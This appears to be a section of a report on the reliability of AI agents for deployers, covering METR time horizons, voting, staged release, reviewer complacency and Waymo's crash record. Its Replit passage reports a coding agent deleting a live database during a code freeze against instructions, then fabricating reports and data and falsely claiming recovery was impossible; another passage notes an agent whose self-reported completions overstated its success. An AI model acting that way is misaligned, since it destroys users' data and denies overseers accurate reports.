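CORE-Bench also shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed every task in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. Claude therefore leads by 49 points when both models run in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by one task when each model runs in its maker's tool.

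Much of the difference came from how agents responded when the code didn't run. Those that found the cause and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that wrote their own code instead. Agents in Codex CLI fixed the original code far more often than those in CORE-Agent.

An update to the agent software can undo the benefit of a better model. The same GPT-5.1 model scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in the later version 0.130.0, where it issued two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. If the airline changes its model and its agent software in the same week, it won't be able to tell which caused an improvement or a decline.

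### METR's time horizons

Most published evidence on recent models concerns capability, not reliability. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work by itself. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

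METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer ones in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it cannot be relied on for three working days of unattended labour. A deployer wants to know how long a task the model can complete with an 80% or 99% success rate.

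A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the formula for errors over many steps again, with minutes in place of steps. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

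t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

With *h* at 27 hours, the results are:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

Each extra nine in the required success rate, such as going from 90% to 99%, shortens the tasks a model can complete at that rate by a factor of about ten. On these assumptions, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take three days' work can reach 99% only on tasks that take less than half an hour.

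### Measured horizons at 80%

METR also publishes 80% horizons, the task lengths at which it estimates a model succeeds 80% of the time. For some models, these are much shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
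|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

If the 27-hour model had the same ratio between its two horizons as one of these models, its 80% horizon would be two to five hours, not 8.7.

The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the failure rate were constant, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance of success on every task of about two hours, and all six of its runs on a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. But METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model can't do some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, its success rate stays below 80% until the tasks become very short.

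This is partly good news for a deployer, because failures on the same third of the tasks each time resemble those of the airline's steady agent. A deployer can't tell from the time horizon alone whether a model fails on the same tasks or at random.

The mixture of tasks also makes the formula unsuitable for extrapolating down to two-minute jobs. A refund that takes staff two minutes would appear safe at 99.9% reliability, but models still fail some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

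Measurement error also explains some of the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that uncertainty in how long tasks take humans tends to lower the 80% horizon. If a task listed at 20 minutes really takes three hours, a model's failure at it counts against its record on short tasks. The same uncertainty may raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction method would lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

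Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. For the same reason, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, like GPT-5's, is poorly determined, since a small change in the success rate would move it a long way.

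METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds. The argument that growing capability alone will make models reliable depends heavily on that expectation.

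The comparison between the two models in the table is less encouraging. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew only two and a half times. But METR changed its set of tasks in between and corrected an error in its analysis in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, then put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With margins that wide, a comparison of two models can't overturn a longer trend.

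The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizon estimated for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis under various assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

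### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks like METR's consist of tasks designed as tests. In 2026, two developers published agents' results on their own employees' work, and these were much lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report under the same title, published in November, put the success rate of agents working without help at 46% on tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

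The two reports are consistent, because the September claim describes what the system can do and the 46% is how often it completes a much shorter task. A manager who read only the September claim might give the agent a three-day project even though it fails at more than half of its three-hour ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal work with the benchmarks, using OpenAI's data and Google's from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates that on 1 September the leading model would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. His central estimates for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the METR figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

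The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a combined index of benchmark scores and looks too high. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate, which implies between two and nine hours at 80%. Naam also estimates the benchmark horizons of the models that OpenAI and Google actually used, which gives ratios of benchmark to office horizon of 33 and 41. With office horizons of 12 and 9 minutes, those ratios imply benchmark horizons of a little over six hours, which fits METR's measurement better. Even so, the 80% horizon is more than 30 times shorter in the office than on the benchmark.

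Several differences between the two kinds of work could explain this. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and marked by a program, while real assignments depend on earlier conversations, unwritten conventions and other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also found that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests, since code that passes every test can still be unfit to use.

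METR's task lengths are also based on how long the work takes people it hires, who don't know the project and so need longer than an employee would. If a job takes a contractor two hours, an agent that completes it is credited with a two-hour task on the benchmark, even if an employee could do the same job in 30 minutes.

An average success rate of 80% is also hard to reach when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose one task in ten is like OpenAI's complex inference coding, where agents succeed 25% of the time. They then have to succeed at 86% of the other tasks to average 80%. Shorter tasks help only if the agent's weak areas improve along with its strong ones.

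Critics of Naam's comparison have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible, which would unfairly lower the agents' success rate. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much each of these causes contributes without seeing the tasks. Deployers should still expect any agent to do worse on their own work than on clean benchmark tasks, and the data from OpenAI suggest the drop can be large.

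Two other tests support this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models everyday work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of capability, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

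### Comparing the old model with the new one

Published scores can't show whether the new version of the refund agent is more reliable, so the airline has to run the old and new versions on the same requests. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 past requests and the new one on 14, which looks like a 30% reduction in failures.

In this example, the new version handles 12 of the 20 requests that the old one got wrong, but fails at 6 that the old one got right, for a total of 14 failures. Only the 18 requests on which the versions differ are evidence of which is better. If the two were equally good, each of these requests would be equally likely to favor either version, and the new version would do better on at least 12 of them about 12% of the time. The airline would need a larger test to be confident of an improvement.

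Some of the 18 changes may also be chance variation between runs. The airline can estimate how many by running the old version twice on the same requests and counting how many results differ.

As with the rewording tests, the airline should also check the six new failures against its limit for each kind of failure.

New failures can also make the agent less predictable to the people who work with it. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 82.1% of the tasks with each of two software designs, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Changing the model can also change which tasks fail. If the airline's staff have learned that the old agent mishandles group bookings, they can catch most of its mistakes by checking those bookings. The new agent may handle group bookings perfectly but fail at something nobody has noticed yet. Until the staff find out what that is, they may miss more errors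 than they did with the old agent, even though the new one is more accurate.

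## Improving reliability and releasing in stages

The airline's trial agent makes ten wrong payments a month, but the airline allows only one. A newer model might meet that limit. The airline can also change the system around the model, usually without access to the model, and give the agent real work only as evidence of its reliability builds up.

### Narrowing the task and moving rules into code

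The easiest way to remove a failure is to stop giving the agent the requests that cause it. If six of the ten wrong payments involve tickets that customers have already changed once, the airline can send all such tickets to staff, leaving four wrong payments. This takes staff time, and it fails whenever the filter that picks out these tickets misses one. Customers may not mention an earlier change, so the filter should check the booking record rather than the message.

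Fixed rules belong in ordinary code. Telling an agent to check a customer's identity before paying makes the check likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the payment tool won't run until the identity check has passed, the agent can't skip the check, however the customer words the request. Moving steps into code also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). If code handles 12 of those steps without error, the success rate rises to 92% (0.99^8).

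Code applies a rule exactly as written to whatever it receives, so if the agent records a medical cancellation as a change of mind, the refund calculator will calculate the wrong amount. Someone also has to update the code whenever the fare rules change.

### Checking outputs automatically

An agent's own report that it has finished is poor evidence that it has succeeded. Jarmak reported 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

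The check also has to cover the exact action that takes effect. Jarmak attaches each verdict to one version of the work, so a revised version needs a new verdict. Without that rule, the refund agent could get approval for a payment of $80 and then send $800.

Many systems let an agent try again when its work fails a check. How well this works depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the check passes every right answer but also lets through one wrong answer in ten, and the agent keeps trying until something passes:

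| Agent's success rate per attempt | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |

On the hardest tasks, the agent mostly produces wrong answers until one is mistakenly accepted. The airline should therefore allow only a few attempts before a person takes over. Jarmak adds that unlimited retries put extra load on a service when it has the least capacity.

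### Repeating and voting

When no program can tell whether an answer is right, the airline can run several copies of the agent and act on the majority decision. The copies should vote on what to do, and the payment should then go out once. If three independent copies are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At 90% each, this gives 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, for three times the computing cost.

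Copies of one model are rarely independent, because they have the same training and read the same fare page. Suppose each copy errs on 10% of requests, and half of those errors are common to all three copies while the rest are independent. On 5% of requests, every copy is wrong, so the majority is wrong too. On the other 95%, each copy errs 5.3% of the time (0.05/0.95), and two or more err 0.8% of the time. The total error rate is 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or 5.8%, so the majority is right on 94.2% of requests.

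| Number of copies | Independent errors | Half of errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 95% |

The airline could instead act only when all three copies agree. If their errors were independent, it would send 27% of requests to staff and get about one in 700 of the rest wrong, even if copies that erred on the same request always gave the same wrong answer. If the copies had half their errors in common, it would send 14% to staff and get 5.8% of the rest wrong, which is no better than following the majority.

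Voting can also make results worse. If each copy has a 40% chance of handling a particular request correctly, a majority vote of three copies has only a 35% chance. Voting would raise the success rate of the airline's erratic agent from 80% to about 90% but would not change the steady agent's.

The main question is therefore how much models' errors overlap, and using models from different companies may not reduce the overlap much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

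Voting can work extremely well when errors are nearly independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. A single wrong move spoils the solution, and an agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 moves. The researchers gave each move to fresh copies of the model and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead. They discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, which tended to contain other errors.

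The three-vote lead explains much of this. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³), which is 99.9% when *p* is 90%. But the researchers had also told the model which strategy to follow, and each move depended only on the current position of the disks. A refund request seldom divides into steps that simple, so the result shows how well voting works after engineers have removed most of the ambiguity from a task.

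### Deferring, limiting permissions and keeping actions reversible

Staff can handle the requests that fall below the confidence threshold, but these tend to arrive at the same time. An agent that hands over 2% of requests in a normal week may hand over 30% in the week of a storm, when the same staff are already busy with cancelled flights. The airline needs a plan for that week, such as telling customers that their refunds will take longer.

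Permissions limit what the agent can do when it is wrong or when an attacker has deceived it. If the refund agent can send refunds only to the original card, a stranger who persuades it to issue one gains nothing. But permissions can't prevent a mistake within those limits, such as a refund of $300 to someone who was owed $200.

Reversible actions give people time to correct such mistakes. The airline could hold each payment for a day before releasing it, and move records to an archive instead of deleting them. A hold helps only if a person or an automated check looks for errors during that day, and it cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's data.

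A payment that times out after the money has left needs its own safeguard. Jarmak describes a method in which the software records its next action with a unique identifier before taking it. If the software crashes, its replacement finds the record and tries again with the same identifier. The bank can then recognise the second request as a repeat and return the first result instead of paying twice. If the bank's system does not support such identifiers, staff must reconcile the software's records with the bank's by hand.

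### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent deleted the live database during the freeze, Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*.

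According to SFist (2025), the agent also ignored an instruction to show every proposed change before making it. Lemkin said that it then fabricated reports and user data, and its messages wrongly stated that recovery was impossible. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also undoes database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* confirms that Replit recovered the data.

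Limited permissions would have stopped the deletion. The freeze and the rule about showing changes were only instructions, and the agent could still change the live database. If it had worked on a separate development copy, without permission to write to the live one, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit introduced this separation afterwards, along with safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

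An approval step would probably have worked too, but only if software had enforced it. Lemkin had asked only for what Jarmak calls an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action. Jarmak distinguishes this from an effective gate, which blocks the action until someone approves it.

The rollback could not prevent the deletion but made it temporary. This only works if the backup is out of the agent's reach, which it wasn't in another database incident that Jarmak analyses. The owner should also test the recovery procedure in advance rather than ask the agent whether recovery is possible. Even with separate databases, changes eventually have to move from the development copy to the live system, and a faulty script can delete data at that point, so a person or a program has to check that step.

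### Why human reviewers stop checking

Companies rely most on human review, which tends to weaken as the agent improves. One reason is that the agent's errors become rarer, and people often miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. No machine was advising them, so misplaced trust in automation can't explain the difference.

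People who get advice from a machine are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group scored 82% and 45%, so even they misclassified most images when the suggestion was wrong.

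A trial with a language model found a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

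These experiments planted errors far more often than a good agent would make them, so people reviewing a deployed agent might be even less alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the effect of AI quality directly by having 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI recommendations. Compared with recruiters who had a weaker AI, those with a better one spent less time and effort on each application and made less accurate assessments.

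The same could happen with refunds. Suppose the pilot agent proposes ten wrong payments a month and a reviewer catches nine. If a better agent proposes only three, but the reviewer has become less careful and catches half of them, the number of wrong payments sent rises from one a month to an average of 1.5. Further improvement would reverse this, since an agent that proposes one wrong payment a month meets the limit without a reviewer.

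The airline can also give reviewers fewer, riskier cases. If a program picks out the riskiest 500 requests each month and eight of the pilot agent's ten wrong payments are among them, the reviewer sees an error about once in 60 cases instead of once in 1,000. The work is less monotonous and takes a twentieth of the time, but the other two wrong payments go out without review.

### From sandbox to full service

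Tests can't cover everything customers will do, so the airline should release even a well-tested agent in stages. Each stage exposes more people to its mistakes, and the airline should write down the conditions for moving on or pulling back before the stage begins. These conditions are only an illustration:

| Stage | What the agent does | Move on when | Pull back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Handles past and simulated requests in a copy of the booking system | It meets every limit the airline can test, including under attack | It makes a severe error that engineers can't explain |
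| Shadow running | Reads live requests and records its decisions, while staff do the work | Wrong payments over three months are within the limit | It fails in a way the sandbox never showed |
| Limited release | Pays up to $100 on 5% of requests, after a one-day hold | Two months pass without a severe failure | It makes one wrong payment |
| Wider release | Pays up to $500 on all requests within its operating conditions | Further extensions start again in the sandbox | It makes four wrong payments in a month, or discloses one customer's data |

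Most of the statistical evidence comes from the sandbox and shadow running. Three months of shadow running provides the 30,000 trials needed under the rule of three for wrong payments, and errors don't affect customers. Grading is also quicker, because staff have already decided each case. If staff and the agent disagree on 300 of 10,000 requests, checking those takes about ten hours, compared with 333 for the full set. This method misses cases where staff and the agent make the same mistake. Shadow running also can't show how customers would respond to the agent's questions, because customers never see them.

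A limited release reduces the damage from problems that nobody foresaw. If the agent turned out to mishandle one payment in ten, it would make 50 wrong payments a month when handling 500 requests, instead of 1,000 in a full release. A limited release provides little evidence about rare failures, however, because it covers only 1,000 requests in two months. An agent that made errors as often as the pilot version would have a 37% chance of making no wrong payments in that time.

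The threshold of four wrong payments is a compromise between false alarms and delay. An agent that averages one wrong payment a month, which is exactly its limit, has about a 2% chance of making four or more in a month by bad luck, while an agent as bad as the pilot version has a 99% chance. But the airline can only count the wrong payments it finds, and a customer who receives too much money may never complain, so staff need to audit a random sample of completed refunds.

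Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action, and not treating success in one class as evidence about another. For example, a year of issuing refunds accurately would not justify letting the agent change bookings.

After release, the airline has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the agent, the requests or the rules. Each week it can rerun a fixed set of old requests and audit new ones. If results on the fixed set get worse, the agent or its software has probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model. If those results hold steady while failures on live requests rise, it is more likely that the requests or the fare rules have changed. A sudden change in the handover rate or the average refund can signal a problem before anyone has graded a case.

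Staff also need a simple way to report incidents, including errors caught in time. Each report should record the request, the agent's actions, the versions of the model and software, and which safeguard failed. Companies can learn from one another's failures through public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which includes the Replit case. That database depends on what journalists and volunteers notice. Operators of driverless cars in the United States have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the record of those crashes is much more complete.

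### How Waymo releases its cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides the most detailed public example of a staged release. In a new city its cars first drive with a specialist aboard, then without one but only for employees, then for invited riders, and finally for anyone with the app. In Houston and Dallas, the last step took from February to August 2026, according to Waymo, and by then the company had carried more than 100,000 invited riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. A new type of vehicle starts again with a specialist aboard.

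Waymo limits each service to a mapped area and treats freeways as a separate step. When it opened its Dallas service to the public, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. It can also reduce service quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater on an impassable road. A recall report published by NHTSA (2026) shows that Waymo that same day began restricting where its cars could drive in bad weather, before it had a software fix. TTNews reports that Waymo also temporarily suspended service in the city.

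### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. They had about 185 crashes causing injury. Waymo estimates that this is 82% fewer than the roughly 1,030 that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

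Waymo's safety data hub gives a breakdown by city up to March 2026, when the total was 220.6 million miles:

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |
| All five | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

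The human crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. The reduction is larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco. A forecast for a new city should therefore start from the local human crash rate rather than from the 82%.

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by researchers who mostly work for Waymo. An early study covered 7.1 million miles. A later one covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The later study's results are close to those from nearly five times the distance, so the early success was not just luck.

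The comparison depends on how the human benchmark is calculated. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 73%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with current traffic rather than with a careful driver.

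Critics have objected that robotaxis sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that this can't explain such a large gap, because empty cars can still injure people outside them. The airbag figures support Waymo's reply, since airbags deploy whether or not a passenger is aboard, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down by 82%.

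The precision of the comparison with human drivers depends on how many crashes there were to count. Another criticism, that Waymo has driven only a few thousandths of one percent of the distance Americans drive in a year, therefore matters little. There are plenty of injuries to count but too few deaths, since human drivers at the national average would have caused only about three over 270 million miles.

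### What the crash rate leaves out

The benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways, where Waymo has had its most persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents and Waymo's response. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

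The June fix did not solve the problem, which came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. He adds that three cars entered closed lanes a few days after another software update on 6 November. However, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November, so that incident may have happened before the update.

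California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and recalled all of its driverless vehicles, 4,488 in total (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It was still working on a fix in late November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

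Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents behind the November recall, so they would not have affected its injury rate even if the benchmark had included freeways. But they show how quickly a fault can spread through a fleet. Thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May, while human drivers make different ones. For the same reason, an airline that runs 50 copies of its refund agent should expect that if one misreads a fare rule, all 50 will.

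Waymo's software update for school buses is another fix that may not have worked. In December 2025 the company issued a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could move off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated every affected car by then, but Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. In November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Crash rates don't include such violations unless there is a collision. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

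Crash rates also don't measure lost service. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars deferred to people in uncertain cases, as their designers intended, but Waymo had not provided enough staff to keep up with so many requests at once.

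## Whether deployers should put reliability before capability

With a limited budget, the airline can either pay for a more capable model or spend the money on testing its current model, adding checks and narrowing the model's task. Several researchers and engineers argue that organisations facing this choice should usually put reliability first.

An airline's AI refund agent spends nearly all its time on ordinary requests, so most of the airline's losses come from ordinary requests that go wrong. Once a model can handle refunds, being able to do much harder tasks adds little. If the airline can't tell which answers are wrong, staff have to check them all, which uses up time the agent was meant to save. When a refund takes ten minutes to process and two to check, checking uses up a fifth of the time saved. If a complicated refund takes eight minutes to check, the agent saves little time.

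### Who holds this view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists in the Princeton group, think deployers should put reliability before capability, with a condition. In their post for deployers, Rabanser and colleagues call reliability "non-negotiable" for automation, but allow a "discount" where someone reviews the output. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 discussion, Cotra and Narayanan considered why agents do well at some jobs and badly at others. Narayanan thought much of the difference came from how serious the errors would be. He found AI tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop on the web, because shopping agents take actions where mistakes have serious consequences.

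The writer Nathan Witkin, in Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, calls reliability "at least as, if not more important than capability" in determining how people will use AI.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, expects the market for agents to be "more limited by defect rate than capabilities". *It's time to be right* (Brooker, 2026) sorts uses by how often an agent makes mistakes and how serious they are. Frequent but harmless mistakes are acceptable in many jobs, such as summarising an email about a soccer league. If mistakes are rare but serious, only experts can use the agent, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. An agent is useful to everybody only when its mistakes are rare and minor.

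Bryan Silverthorn, who leads Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, wants agents "reliable enough to trust with real business processes". He has a commercial interest, since Amazon quotes him on a page that promotes its agent-building service, Nova Act, as reliable. Brooker's article also recommends several AWS products.

Amazon and the Princeton group disagree about how much reliability is enough. Amazon says automation becomes useful at just over 90%, which would mean nearly 1,000 failed refund requests a month, while the Princeton group wants at least 99.9% for unsupervised high-stakes work. Amazon also reports that its compliance agents handle 2 billion transactions a day with 96% accuracy. If that means they get 96% of transactions right, they make 80 million errors a day, which is tolerable only if the errors are trivial or something else catches them.

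### Evidence from users and workplaces

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its assistant Claude to be interviewed by the model. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and came out in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Unreliability was the most frequent concern, raised by 26.7% of participants, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The unreliability category included the complaint that checking AI's output defeats the purpose of using it.

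The survey is good evidence that the problem is common among users, but weaker evidence about priorities. Nearly three-quarters of participants did not mention unreliability, and 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. However, people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes were unlikely to take part. The results don't show how many users would accept a less capable model in return for fewer errors.

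Witkin cites two studies of AI at work. Pan and colleagues found, as of February 2026, that 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Demirer, Yang and Musolff studied 100,000 software developers and found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Coding activity per release therefore more than doubled (2.8/1.3).

We would expect both results if people spent much of their time checking and correcting agents, but there are other explanations. A company may keep tasks short to save money, and a release also depends on design, approvals and customers. And a 30% increase in releases is a substantial gain from an imperfect tool.

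Witkin also lists ten recent benchmarks on which the best models did poorly. Most of the scores are average success rates, so a low score may mean that the tasks were too hard for the model, not that its results were erratic. Two of the benchmarks also report repeated attempts, which helps to separate these explanations:

| Benchmark and model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt | Expected if every task were equally risky |
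|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support at a bank, GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (four attempts) | 2% |
| Tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% | 29% (five attempts) | 29% |

The model repeatedly succeeded at some banking tasks and repeatedly failed at others, so a more capable model might be the right remedy. Its failures on the tax tasks look as random as those of the airline's erratic agent, unless the benchmark's makers calculated the 29% from the 78%. A tax firm could not have avoided random failures by withholding certain kinds of task from the model.

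Another benchmark removes information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent asks for it. At its release, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts if they had all the information, and 4% to 24% if they had to notice a gap and ask. Incomplete requests are routine in most offices, so these results support the view that peak ability is a poor guide to everyday results.

### A break-even calculation for the refund agent

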